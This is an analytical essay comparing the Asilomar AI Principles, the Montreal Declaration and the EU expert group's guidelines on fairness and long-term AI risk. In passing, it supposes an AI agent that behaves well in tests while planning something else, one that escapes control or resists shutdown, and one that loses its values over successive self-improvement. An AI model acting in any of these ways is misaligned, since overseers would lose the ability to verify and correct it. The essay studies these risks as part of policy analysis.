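Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, would have deleted "highly" from the phrase "highly autonomous AI systems" in the value alignment principle. In Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), he said that COMPAS discriminated against black people and so already had a value alignment problem. He also cited Tay, a chatbot that did not share "our community values" about racism and sexism. He said that many people at the conference regarded alignment as a topic for long-term research, but that it was also a problem for existing "stupid AI systems". He hoped that solutions for these narrow systems would become components of solutions for more intelligent ones, and called them "training wheels".

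His comment gives a common reason for covering both deployed algorithms and future agents more clearly than anything in the 23 principles. It identifies the same fault in COMPAS and a future agent, and predicts that work on one will help with the other. But it also simplifies the COMPAS case, since telling a designer to align the score with human values would not settle the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica over which measure of fairness to use.

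Francesca Rossi wanted to extend principle 10 to systems that advise people, including those where "the human is the final decision maker", which would clearly cover a risk score. She agreed with Walsh that the problem needed attention now, and suggested writing down the relevant values for every job and task (Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017)). She was thinking mainly of a doctor or other professional working in a team with a machine, and she wanted the machine's values to match the professional's. In a courtroom, the machine would have to match the judge's values, which a defendant might also want protection from.

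In a comment on shared prosperity, Yoshua Bengio said he feared that people would use AI irresponsibly or maliciously, and thought this more likely in a violent and unequal society. "Making AI beneficial for all is very central to the safety question," he said. By this argument, a fairer distribution of wealth would make AI safer at any level of capability. The argument does not extend to discrimination by algorithms, since a country could share its wealth widely and still score people with a biased algorithm. Principle 15 states the goal of sharing prosperity but does not include Bengio's argument.

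Weld and Roman Yampolskiy both supported Principle 19, but for nearly opposite reasons. Weld said that as a scientist he was against unjustified assumptions of any kind, but he disliked what he took to be the principle's implication, that superhuman general AI might arrive very soon. He considered this a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. He had made a similar complaint in GeekWire in May 2016, when he urged the White House to use its workshops for "the real dangers, not imaginary ones". Yampolskiy, who had worked on IEEE's General AI chapter, said that cryptographers plan for the worst case, so safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible. He added that nobody would be worse off if this turned out to be wrong, which ignores the resources the precautions would take.

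Weld still thought some work would help with both concerns, such as building machines that could explain what they had learned. Doctors would need explanations from a program that recommends a treatment, and people would need them long before they could trust an AGI. He also argued that danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on how much it can do unsupervised. Knight Capital's trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while DeepMind's far more intelligent Go program, AlphaGo, had hurt nobody. He concluded that any autonomous system with the power to do serious damage needs constraints on its behaviour. Weld said he applauded support for AGI research, but he objected to the attention superintelligence received.

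These links appear in the interviews, where Walsh connected COMPAS with superintelligence and Bengio connected inequality with misuse, but not in the principles themselves. The institute published the comments to start a discussion, and described the principles in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) as material for debate and "aspirational goals". Walsh called them a work in progress, but the wording of principle 10 has not changed.

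### Blue and Hogan's criticism

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, two Canadian academics, made the most detailed case against the process in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They argued that the institute had used the prestige of the 1975 meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority now. They thought this drew attention away from documented harms such as racism, surveillance and poor working conditions. They also objected that the public had no say in the agenda and that people with money in AI were setting the terms of its regulation.

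The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 discussed laboratory hazards that they understood well, and most of them worked in publicly funded science. Paul Berg, who organised that meeting, warned in 2008 that it would be too late for the same approach once corporate scientists dominated a field. The 2017 conference had speakers from Google, Facebook, DeepMind, Apple and OpenAI, and its sponsors included Musk and Tallinn.

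Alexander's friendly account also supports them. He called the conference a "coming-out party for AI safety research" and described how the organisers attracted people with sessions on weapons, biased algorithms and jobs, then scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. In his telling, sceptics could attend without embarrassment and heard prestigious colleagues call for an end to the taboo on the subject. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) began its summary of the principles with arms races and value misalignment.

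Blue and Hogan were wrong about who was there. Their attendance figure is several times the number on the organisers' list. They name Meredith Whittaker among the critics who were "conspicuously absent", but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had complained months earlier that future AI was receiving too much attention, both spoke on the panel about AI and law. The other critics Blue and Hogan name, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, are not on the list.

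The text of the principles is the best reply to the charge of longtermism. Only five of the 23 principles are under the longer-term heading, and several of the others, on privacy, courts and shared wealth, make sense without any reference to superintelligence. The text is a weaker defence on fairness, because no principle mentions discrimination, even though Crawford, Calo, Whittaker and the head of a leading civil liberties group all attended. Their presence shows that the organisers invited critics, but not how much influence the critics had.

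Blue and Hogan are largely right about public participation. The institute opened web pages for comments on each principle, listed in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) invited anyone to give an opinion that August, but the attendees had already voted by then. Blue and Hogan quote the institute's defence that meetings of experts improve common understanding. That is a good reason to hold such a meeting, but it doesn't justify leaving everyone else out of the drafting.

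The charge that the process served industry looks weaker given what the Future of Life Institute did later. In March 2023 it quoted principle 20 in an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Blue and Hogan themselves observed that a pause conflicts with the companies' pursuit of profit. That October the institute and the youth group Encode Justice proposed three US policies to address both current and future harms from AI, whereas the principles had not proposed action that covered both. In September 2025, according to its open letters page, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", although principle 23 had not required anyone to consult the public.

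### California's endorsement

The principles had more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017). In August 2018 California's legislature adopted a resolution, ACR 215, supporting all 23 principles.

That same month, the legislature passed the law on pretrial risk scores that prompted the Partnership on AI's ten requirements. Principle 8 would have been a natural standard for those scores, but ACR 215 was a resolution that only expressed an opinion, so no one had to apply it.

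Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a second resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. It reprints the principles and would have the legislature support them as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. By then 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed the principles. The measure had 70 sponsors from both parties, but it was apparently never adopted. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the date of enactment as 30 November 2024, but that is also the day the two-year session ended. The legislative record for the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows only that the measure passed the Assembly and went to a judiciary committee in August 2023.

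Endorsing the whole list was easy because it required nothing of endorsers and set no priorities among the principles. A legislator worried about sentencing algorithms and another worried about superintelligence could vote for the same text and expect different things from it.

### Principle 22 and the 14-day wait

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself, was speculative in 2017. At a workshop just before the conference, Walsh and other researchers debated whether it would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

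Principle 22 covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth. That does not quite describe the models of a company that uses its newest model to help build the next one, because the company has not necessarily designed either model to improve itself, and people still choose what to build. A strict reader could conclude that the principle does not apply. But the principle is meant to guard against an intelligence explosion, which could begin even while the company's staff still direct the work.

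Dario Amodei attended the 2017 conference as an OpenAI researcher and later became chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. He described the wait as an experiment.

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast models follow one another. Let *w* be the wait, *T* the time until the next model, and *s* the factor by which a new model speeds up research. If researchers work without AI during the wait, the share of progress they lose is

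$$\frac{w}{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a new model makes research ten times faster. A two-week wait would reduce progress by about 7 percent if models arrive 26 weeks apart, and by 45 percent if they arrive four weeks apart. The real losses would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. Still, a fixed wait slows research most when models arrive in quick succession, which is also when outsiders would have the least time to react.

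Whether this amounts to the "strict safety and control measures" of principle 22 depends on how Anthropic uses the two weeks. Staff could test a model before it has any influence on its successor, and stop if they find something wrong. If they only wait, the same model starts the same work two weeks later. The commitment also binds only Anthropic, which can end the experiment at any time. Competitors that don't wait would gain up to two weeks with every model, creating the kind of pressure to cut corners that principle 5 was meant to prevent.

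## The Montreal Declaration, 2017 to 2018

On 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum on the social effects of AI, the Université de Montréal released a short draft declaration and asked the public to help improve it. *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (Travers, 2017) put attendance at about 400. The public was involved much earlier than at Asilomar, where outsiders could comment only after the attendees had voted.

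Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (June 2018), a progress report, contains the draft and the early results of the consultation. A committee of nine wrote the draft, including Bengio and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project.

### Seven values, one sentence each

The draft consisted of a preamble and seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Each value had a single sentence, which the committee kept simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and add to it. The sentence on justice was nonetheless more explicit than anything in the Asilomar Principles. It called for AI development that aims to eliminate discrimination, including discrimination based on gender, age, mental and physical abilities, sexual orientation, ethnic and social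 origins, and religion.

Two passages in the draft also related to the long-term concerns. In the preamble, the committee wrote that people could now create autonomous, intelligent, non-human agents, and might in the long term build "ethical machines" that follow moral principles in making decisions. It asked whether such developments were responsible and desirable. The sentence on autonomy called for AI development that promotes human autonomy and controls the autonomy of computer systems. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell had founded at Berkeley, published *The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) to publicise the draft.

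### Forty-five tables and the year 2025

From February to April 2018, more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups took part in 15 workshops. Most were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries, and two were full-day events in Montreal and Quebec City. Participants sat at 45 tables, and each group discussed a short story set in 2025. They listed the ethical problems in the story, then worked back to what Quebec should do about them between 2018 and 2020. Finally, they wrote an imaginary newspaper front page dated 2020 that announced their first measure.

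Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* gives several of the scenarios, and others are in the June report.

| Sector | Tables | A scenario for 2025 | What participants proposed or demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 12 | A robot called Vigilo looks after Soline, an elderly woman with dementia | Research on open-source algorithms |
| Smart city | 11 | A smart fridge and other devices send a couple's data to their health insurer | Stronger consumer law, and a right to configure connected devices |
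| Education | 9 | AlterEgo, a teacher's assistant, detects pupils with learning disabilities | Digital training for professionals, students and parents |
| Justice and policing | 8 | Police use AI to make preventive arrests | A human part in every final decision |
| Work | 5 | A delivery firm may automate a third of its jobs | A $2 billion insurance fund, paid for by gains in productivity |

Another justice scenario was about parole. Participants at one table that discussed it wanted transparency and accountability for how developers had made the tool, what data it used and what effects it had. Both could have helped Paul Zilly. Most participants in every sector also asked for a rule that a human must make the final decision, but this would not have helped him, because a judge did decide his sentence.

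In the self-driving car scenario, the cars travel at 50 km/h in fenced lanes and 25 km/h everywhere else. Campaigners for walking and cycling disrupt the fenced lanes, knowing that the cars' software puts the safety of people outside them first. Eight residents discussed the scenario at a Montreal library. They worried about hackers, worse settings for poor districts, and losing the freedom to travel on impulse. They proposed library courses on self-driving transport and a committee with real power over how the city introduced it.

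The organisers had avoided the question of whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, because they thought that how a problem is framed strongly affects what people notice. Their choice of sectors and date also affected what participants noticed, since people who spend three hours on a scenario about a fridge in 2025 are unlikely to bring up superintelligence. But one participant asked who would check what AI was doing if it analysed things too complex for the human mind. Amodei and colleagues had called this problem scalable oversight, and the organisers recorded it under transparency.

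### From seven values to ten principles

Participants at each table chose two or three priorities. Responsibility was a priority at 29 of the 45 tables, autonomy at 26, privacy at 25, well-being at 23, knowledge and justice at 21 each, and democracy at 16. The final text, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appeared on 4 December. It has ten principles, each with several numbered articles.

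| Value in the draft | Principle in the final text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being | Five articles replaced one sentence |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy | The clause on controlling computer systems' autonomy disappeared |
| Justice | Equity; diversity and inclusion | Participants had treated social inequality and discrimination as separate problems |
| Privacy | Privacy and intimacy | People gained a right to disconnect |
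| Knowledge | None of its own | Critical thinking and propaganda moved to autonomy |
| Democracy | Democratic participation | It took in participants' demands for transparency |
| Responsibility | Responsibility; prudence | Participants had worried about reliability and security |
| None | Solidarity | It reflects fears of losing human contact in care and teaching |
| None | Sustainable development | Participants had raised the energy and materials that AI uses |

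It is hard to know how many of these changes came from the public, since academics wrote the final text and might have added the environment anyway. But the June report had already identified environmental issues, diversity, equity and prudence as possible new principles, and all four became principles six months later, which is good evidence that the workshops influenced the declaration.

The revision also dropped age and disability from the list of grounds for discrimination, although the words "among other things" could still cover them. It replaced autonomous agents in the preamble with autonomous "systems" that perform complex tasks, and it removed the question about ethical machines. These last two changes leave the final text further from the long-term concerns than the draft was.

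### What the articles require

Five of the principles matter most for deployed algorithms and future agents.

| Principle | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Democratic participation (5) | Creators must understand any system that makes decisions affecting a person's life or reputation, and the people affected should get a justification in language they understand. Authorities must be able to inspect code. Those responsible must report errors and security breaches, including to the people affected. Citizens should be able to debate the aims and limits of important public systems. AI research should stay open to all. |
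| Equity (6) | Systems must not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination. AI must help to end domination based on power, wealth or knowledge, and reduce inequality. Working conditions must be acceptable at every stage, from mining to data processing. |
| Diversity and inclusion (7) | AI must not standardise opinions and behaviour, or lock people into a profile. Development teams must reflect the diversity of society. Each kind of service needs enough variety to prevent monopolies. |
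| Prudence (8) | Developers must anticipate harm as far as possible and take steps to avoid it. Systems must pass strict tests before release. Restricting access to an algorithm is prudent when its misuse would endanger the public and is very likely. |
| Responsibility (9) | Only humans can be responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations. A human must make the final decision on important matters where time and circumstances permit. Only humans may decide to kill. |

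The declaration is far more specific about fairness than the Asilomar Principles. Under it, Zilly could have demanded to know the main factors behind his score. The word "reproduce" in the article on discrimination prevents a developer from defending a biased score by arguing that it accurately reflects past arrests. The article does not specify which measure of equality a court should use, so Northpointe and ProPublica could both have cited it.

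The last article on responsibility is weaker. It states that when a system causes harm but is "proven to be reliable" and people used it as intended, blaming its developers or users is unreasonable. The glossary defines a reliable system as one that performs its task as expected, with a probability of success between 51 and 100 percent. ProPublica's figures show how little this demands. With *p* as the share of a group with a new arrest, the share of people whom COMPAS classified correctly is

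$$p\,(1-FNR)+(1-p)(1-FPR)$$

This comes to about 64 percent for black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants. By those numbers, COMPAS was reliable. If courts used it as its makers intended, nobody would be to blame for its errors, however unequal they were.

The glossary also describes 51 percent as better than chance, which is true only when a system chooses between two equally likely answers. If 1 percent of patients have a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99 percent of the time.

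### General AI, superintelligence and loss of control

The final Declaration does not mention General AI, superintelligence or loss of control in its preamble, articles or glossary. But it defines an AI system as any computing system that uses AI algorithms, which is broad enough to include a future agent.

Université de Montréal's June report explains why the project kept to nearer problems. Its introduction argues that choosing the aims of social life is a task for human intelligence, not calculation. It adds that if an AI ever could make that choice, humanity would have a different and far more important problem than today's. The organisers did not expect this in the short or medium term, so they based the whole Declaration on the assumption that people would set the aims. A later chapter notes that most people still associate AI with menacing, conscious machines from films, and contrasts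 these with the ordinary algorithms of Google, Amazon and Facebook.

This reasoning does not rebut Bostrom's argument. In his example of the happy sponsor, a human chose the aim, so the danger remains even if no machine ever chooses its own.

The organisers probably left out the long-term concerns on purpose. They praised the Asilomar Principles as an earlier initiative, but they took Bengio's warning about irresponsible and malicious use from that conference. They also wrote that people who spent their time debating whether AI was really intelligent would only postpone the problem until nobody could steer the technology any more. That argument supports preparing for superintelligence at least as well as it supports regulating hiring software.

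Several articles could also apply to future agents. The most demanding, article 5.7, requires that people be able to verify "at all times" that a system is doing what its makers programmed it for and what people use it for. In principle, this would cover an agent that behaves well in tests while planning to do something else. But nobody knew how to verify this for a very capable agent, and the article has no instructions for a developer who cannot do it.

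The duty of prudence concerns harm from the *use* of AI, and the tests in article 8.3 come before a system goes on the market. A company could train a dangerous agent and use it only in its own laboratory without ever reaching that stage. Article 8.3 does include a useful requirement that the tests themselves not put lives in danger. Andrew Critch had made a similar point to the White House when he warned against building a superintelligent machine just to see what it does.

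Article 8.2 supports restricting access to an algorithm only if its misuse is highly probable. Suppose that the misuse of one algorithm has a 60 percent chance of injuring 100 people, and the misuse of another has a 1 percent chance of injuring a million. The expected number of injuries is 60 for the first and 10,000 for the second, but the article supports restricting only the first. Its wording therefore excludes the unlikely but enormous harms involved in many long-term concerns.

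The articles on human decisions have a different limit, because they govern only decisions that people hand over to machines. Article 9.2 gives people the final decision only "where time and circumstance permit", so the exception covers more cases as systems become faster. Article 9.3, on the decision to kill, has no such exception. It would forbid an army from letting a drone choose its own targets, whatever the drone's capabilities. But an agent that escapes control makes decisions nobody gave it, so people could obey both articles in full and still face such an agent.

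### When principles conflict

The Declaration's opening reading guide directly addresses conflicts between principles, which the Asilomar Principles do not. It states that the ten principles have no order of importance, that circumstances may give one more weight than another, and that readers must interpret them consistently. As a general rule, the scope of one principle limits the scope of another.

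Under article 5.10, AI research should remain open to everyone, but article 8.2 recommends restricting access to some algorithms. A reader who follows the guide can conclude that research should be open except where misuse is both dangerous and likely, because article 8.2 specifies when to restrict access. Article 5.5 is clearer still, since the same sentence that opens the code of public authorities to all also makes an exception for dangerous algorithms.

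The text sets no such boundary for most conflicts. A city choosing between funding an audit of its benefits software and funding research on controlling future agents would learn from the guide that neither equity nor prudence automatically comes first, but not which circumstances should favor one over the other. The Declaration therefore fails the fourth test, although it makes a better attempt than the other documents so far.

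The organisers did not rank the values because they thought any fixed order would sacrifice some values to others, such as liberty to security, and that the public should make these choices case by case. One of their examples was a medical app that uses personal data without consent but cures serious illnesses more effectively. Public debate is a sensible way to decide whether to allow the app, or which errors a risk score should avoid. It is less suitable for decisions about a future agent, since the people at risk may live in many countries and may not know that a company is building it.

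### One concern or two

Much of the Declaration's unity comes from leaving out long-term concerns. It connects fairness with near-term safety quite well. Its duty to report errors applies to both a biased hiring filter and a faulty hospital robot, and it could extend to more capable agents as they come into use. But because the Declaration covers only near-term concerns, it cannot cross-reference them with long-term ones.

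The preamble contains a possible reason for caution about both deployed algorithms and future agents. It warns against the illusion that people can master the future through calculations, and holds that numbers cannot determine what has moral value. That is a fair criticism of a court that treats a risk score as a measure of what a defendant deserves. It is also close to Eckersley's later argument that a powerful system should not follow a strict formula for ranking outcomes. The Declaration, however, discusses societies that govern by algorithm and does not apply the idea to an agent with a goal of its own.

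Covering fewer topics can be a reasonable choice, and it left the Declaration room for details on discrimination, working conditions and monopolies that Asilomar's broader list lacks. But developers of advanced agents will find only duties about testing and responsibility in it, with no warning about badly stated goals or resistance to shutdown.

### Objections and replies

People who followed the workshops asked whether the project was an academic exercise, whether the world needed another ethics manifesto, and whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. Some participants doubted that governments were able or willing to regulate such a profitable technology. The organisers accepted that these doubts had a basis in history, but replied that criticism alone would not stop the technology or change its direction, and asked the critics to take part.

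This reply assumes that AI development will go ahead. Some participants did not take that for granted. Proposals from the tables included a moratorium and, in at least one case, turning AI into a public service run by civil servants. Neither proposal appears in the ten principles.

The organisers also answered the objection that ordinary people know too little to judge. They relied partly on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. If each of *n* people has the same probability *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the probability that a majority is right (for odd *n*) is

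$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

When each person's chance of being right, *p*, is 60 percent, the majority vote of a group of seven is right 71 percent of the time, and that of a group of 45 is right about 91 percent of the time. When *p* is 40 percent, these figures fall to 29 and 9 percent, so the larger group does worse.

The organisers acknowledged that people who talk to one another do not judge independently. They hoped that good information and careful moderation would raise *p*, the probability that each participant judges correctly, enough to compensate, and they held many small meetings instead of one large one. This defence is reasonable for factual questions about existing technology, but weaker for questions about values, which may have no right answer, and for forecasts of General AI, where even experts may do no better than chance.

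The participants were also less varied in background and age than the method required. A large majority had education beyond secondary school and were between 19 and 34. A café at the Maison d'Haïti, where secondary school students met retired people from the neighbourhood, raised points about cooking and affection that no other group had found in the smart fridge scenario.

The June report overstates how far participants agreed. It claims that all the tables settled on three main solutions: legal measures, training and independent bodies to oversee AI. By its own count, 34 of the 45 tables proposed legal measures, 29 proposed training and 26 proposed new or existing bodies.

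### After the signing

The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration* reported that about 500 people attended the signing in December 2018, and described the principles as a basis for new rules and laws. Dilhac later presented the Declaration to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he introduced the subject with automated administrative decisions, default options and personalised recommendations, all of which concern deployed algorithms.

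The later projects listed by Université de Montréal have a similar focus. They include a summer school on responsible AI and human rights, and work on access to AI for people with disabilities, which partly makes up for the omission of disability from the Declaration's article on discrimination. In August 2025, *Co-Producing AI* listed harms such as biased predictive policing, face recognition that fails more often on people of color, and discriminatory hiring software, then cited the Declaration and IEEE's work as high-level guidance.

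The Declaration is still open for signature and is available in ten languages. Its drafters called it an open document that people should revise as the technology changed, but the official web version, Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, still has the ten principles of 2018. A copying mistake in that version repeats one article on autonomy and leaves out the article that forbids public institutions to use AI to promote a particular idea of the good life.

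The year in which the scenarios were set has passed, and some articles have become harder to comply with. Under article 5.9, users should easily be able to tell whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person. In 2018 the organisers wrote that people could recognise a chatbot within minutes. By 2026 chatbots could talk fluently about almost anything, so users depended much more on companies to tell them when they were talking to one.

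## The European expert group's guidelines, from the December 2018 draft to the 2019 text

On 18 December 2018, two weeks after the Montreal Declaration appeared, a group of experts working for the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI. Unlike the Montreal organisers, who had left out General AI, the group included a short passage on it and argued about that passage until the last hour of its last meeting.

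The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write two documents: ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and policy recommendations for governments. Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had 52 members from 28 countries. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including those from lobby associations. Ten members came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics.

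The members had to adopt the guidelines by consensus, whereas a principle at Asilomar could pass even if a tenth of those present objected. Any member could write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Because the consensus covered the document as a whole, members who signed it did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

### Fairness and safety in the draft

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) presents principles based on fundamental rights, followed by ten requirements and then questions for developers. The experts listed the requirements alphabetically, from accountability to transparency, to stress that all ten were equally important.

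Non-discrimination is one of the ten requirements, and fairness also affects several others. Under accountability, the experts wrote that money may compensate a patient whose medical claim a system wrongly refuses, but that for a victim of discrimination, an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much as money. They also wanted laypeople to be able to understand how an algorithm reaches decisions that significantly affect their lives. This would have given Paul Zilly a better case for seeing how COMPAS calculated his score.

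The draft connects fairness with near-term safety. In discussing robustness, the experts warned that results nobody can reproduce may lead to unintended discrimination, and that tampering with a system can cause discrimination or physical injury. A single test might therefore find a weakness that can cause both kinds of harm.

### The passage on longer-term concerns

The first chapter closes with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, mass scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The experts said they had not agreed on how worrying any of these were. They repeated this caveat before the last concern, which they called "highly controversial", and asked the public for its views.

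They gave three examples of longer-term concerns, each with an explanatory note:

- Artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering, and conscious systems might need rights.
- Artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgements and act on them, might make it hard to keep responsibility with humans.
- General AI that improved itself without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

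The third note differs from Bostrom's argument. He feared an agent that protects a bad goal, while the experts feared that a system could start with good values and lose them as each version built the next. Suppose each version passes its values on intact with probability *q*. The chance that they survive *n* rounds is then

$$P=q^n$$

If *q* is 99 percent, the chance after 50 rounds is only about 60 percent. (This assumes that the rounds are independent and that nobody corrects an error along the way.)

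The experts accepted that such scenarios might be very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm justified spending resources on reducing the uncertainty. But a further note defined a "black swan" as an event so rare that scientific methods cannot compute its probability. It was therefore unclear how anyone could judge these events unlikely or decide how much to spend on them.

The ten requirements begin on the next page and are not connected to this passage, though some of them cover problems that future agents would have. The experts wanted more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy. They also wanted systems to behave as intended even "when feedback signals become sparser", which is close to the problem of scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and they recommended a mechanism for safe shutdown. A sentence or two could have presented these requirements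 as a response to concerns about both current systems and future agents. Instead, at the end of the first chapter, the experts only advised readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern".

### What the final text kept

The group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. It groups non-discrimination with diversity and fairness, and safety with robustness, but keeps accountability separate. The passage about the longer term moved from the first chapter to a section of examples at the back, after the questions for developers.

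| December 2018 draft | April 2019 text |
|---|---|
| A notice that members disagreed about the passage | No notice, but a note records that some members took the examples seriously and many others thought them unrealistic |
| Current AI works only in specific domains and needs experts to specify its targets | Kept almost unchanged |
| Long-term concerns "can be identified" | They can be "hypothesized" |
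| The probability may be very low and the harm very high | The impact would be high and developments are uncertain |
| Consciousness, moral agents and self-improving General AI, in the main text | Moved to the note, which adds superintelligence and "transformative AI" but no longer mentions self-improvement |
| Three notes explaining what might go wrong | Removed |
| A call to invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Replaced by a call for regular assessments |
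| Nobody can compute the probability of a black swan | People can usually estimate it only with high uncertainty |

The last change is an improvement, because planners can use a rough estimate. But the three notes contained the only explanation of why anyone should worry. Without the notes, readers find a list of unfamiliar terms and learn that many experts dismissed them. It is also unclear who should carry out the regular assessments the text calls for.

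The draft had offered "no set way" to resolve conflicts between principles. The final guidelines require developers to document their trade-offs and not to go ahead with a system in its current form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. That rule could stop a biased hiring filter or an agent that nobody can control. It does not help an official divide a budget between these two problems, so it fails the fourth test.

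### Who wanted the passage out

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the group and had helped to write the passage. He conceded that its scenarios were very unlikely, but thought it wrong to ignore them. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were also responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and proposed several, including citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

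In April 2019, Metzinger publicly accused industry of using ethical debate to delay regulation, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment. The two had worked together on late additions that the group did not use. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though "a compromise of which I am not proud". In his view, they kept the fundamental rights and abstract principles but lost the substance on long-term risks and concrete applications.

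The evidence for Metzinger's charge against industry is stronger on the red lines than on General AI. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had played down the risks of AI, and that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. But the two people Klöver and Fanta name as threatening to leave over the long-term passage, the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, were academics. Smuha confirms that on General AI, members often did not divide by type of organisation. She adds that most accepted the need to assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether General AI and moral agents were such risks.

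Floridi had set out his reasons in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, where he argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that fear of them distracted people from the real problems of digital technology. There was also a practical reason to leave the passage out. The guidelines were for people building or using AI in 2019, and a company selling a hiring filter could do nothing about whether future machines became conscious. This reason is weaker for the note on lost alignment, because it is useful to check that any updated system, including a hiring filter, still does what its designers intended.

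Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely", but a short paragraph remained, and so did the note they quoted. Metzinger's statement that the document contained no non-negotiable principles is also slightly overstated, since the final text describes some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. He did lose the list of forbidden uses, which would have been much easier to enforce than those rights, and the name for it.

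### More than 500 comments

The public consultation drew more than 500 comments by 1 February 2019. Commenters disagreed about General AI and moral agents in much the same way as the experts had, and Smuha names these topics as the clearest case of contradictory advice.

Some responses show what different groups wanted instead of that debate. EKD (2019), the Brussels office of Germany's Protestant Church, objected that the draft gave concrete examples of AI's opportunities but was vague about its risks. ETNO, which represents European telecoms companies, asked for principles proportionate to risk. The summary of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recommends learning from cybersecurity specialists, exploring different degrees of openness in research, promoting a culture of responsibility,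 and developing technical and policy solutions. A developer could start on most of these at once, whatever the chances of superintelligence, although the Centre might have been expected to defend the long-term passage above all.

### The Parliament's resolution of 2017

The European Parliament had made a similar cut two years earlier. On 16 February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123 to ask the Commission for civil law rules on robotics. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who drafted the resolution, had originally warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that this could threaten people's control over it and even the survival of the species. The adopted text still says, in one line of its preamble, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term", but it omits the threat to survival.

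The proposals on liability are more detailed. Parliament asked the Commission to consider strict liability, under which a victim must prove only that damage occurred and that the robot caused it. Under the alternative, liability would fall on whoever could have reduced the risk. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they cause.

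Parliament's idea that a trainer's responsibility should grow with a robot's autonomy and capacity to learn could have connected the remark about superintelligence with the rest, since it applies to a delivery robot and, in theory, to a far more capable agent. But compensation works only if people survive to pay and claim it, so it is a poor remedy for the danger in Delvaux's first draft.

### Separate duties in the AI Act

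In its second document, published in June 2019, the expert group asked governments to consider binding rules for the critical concerns. The Commission's first response, a policy paper of February 2020, disappointed many members. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, went much further. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines, and its rules address most of the five critical concerns.

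| Critical concern in 2018 | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | A ban on live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Covert AI systems | A duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Citizen scoring | A ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
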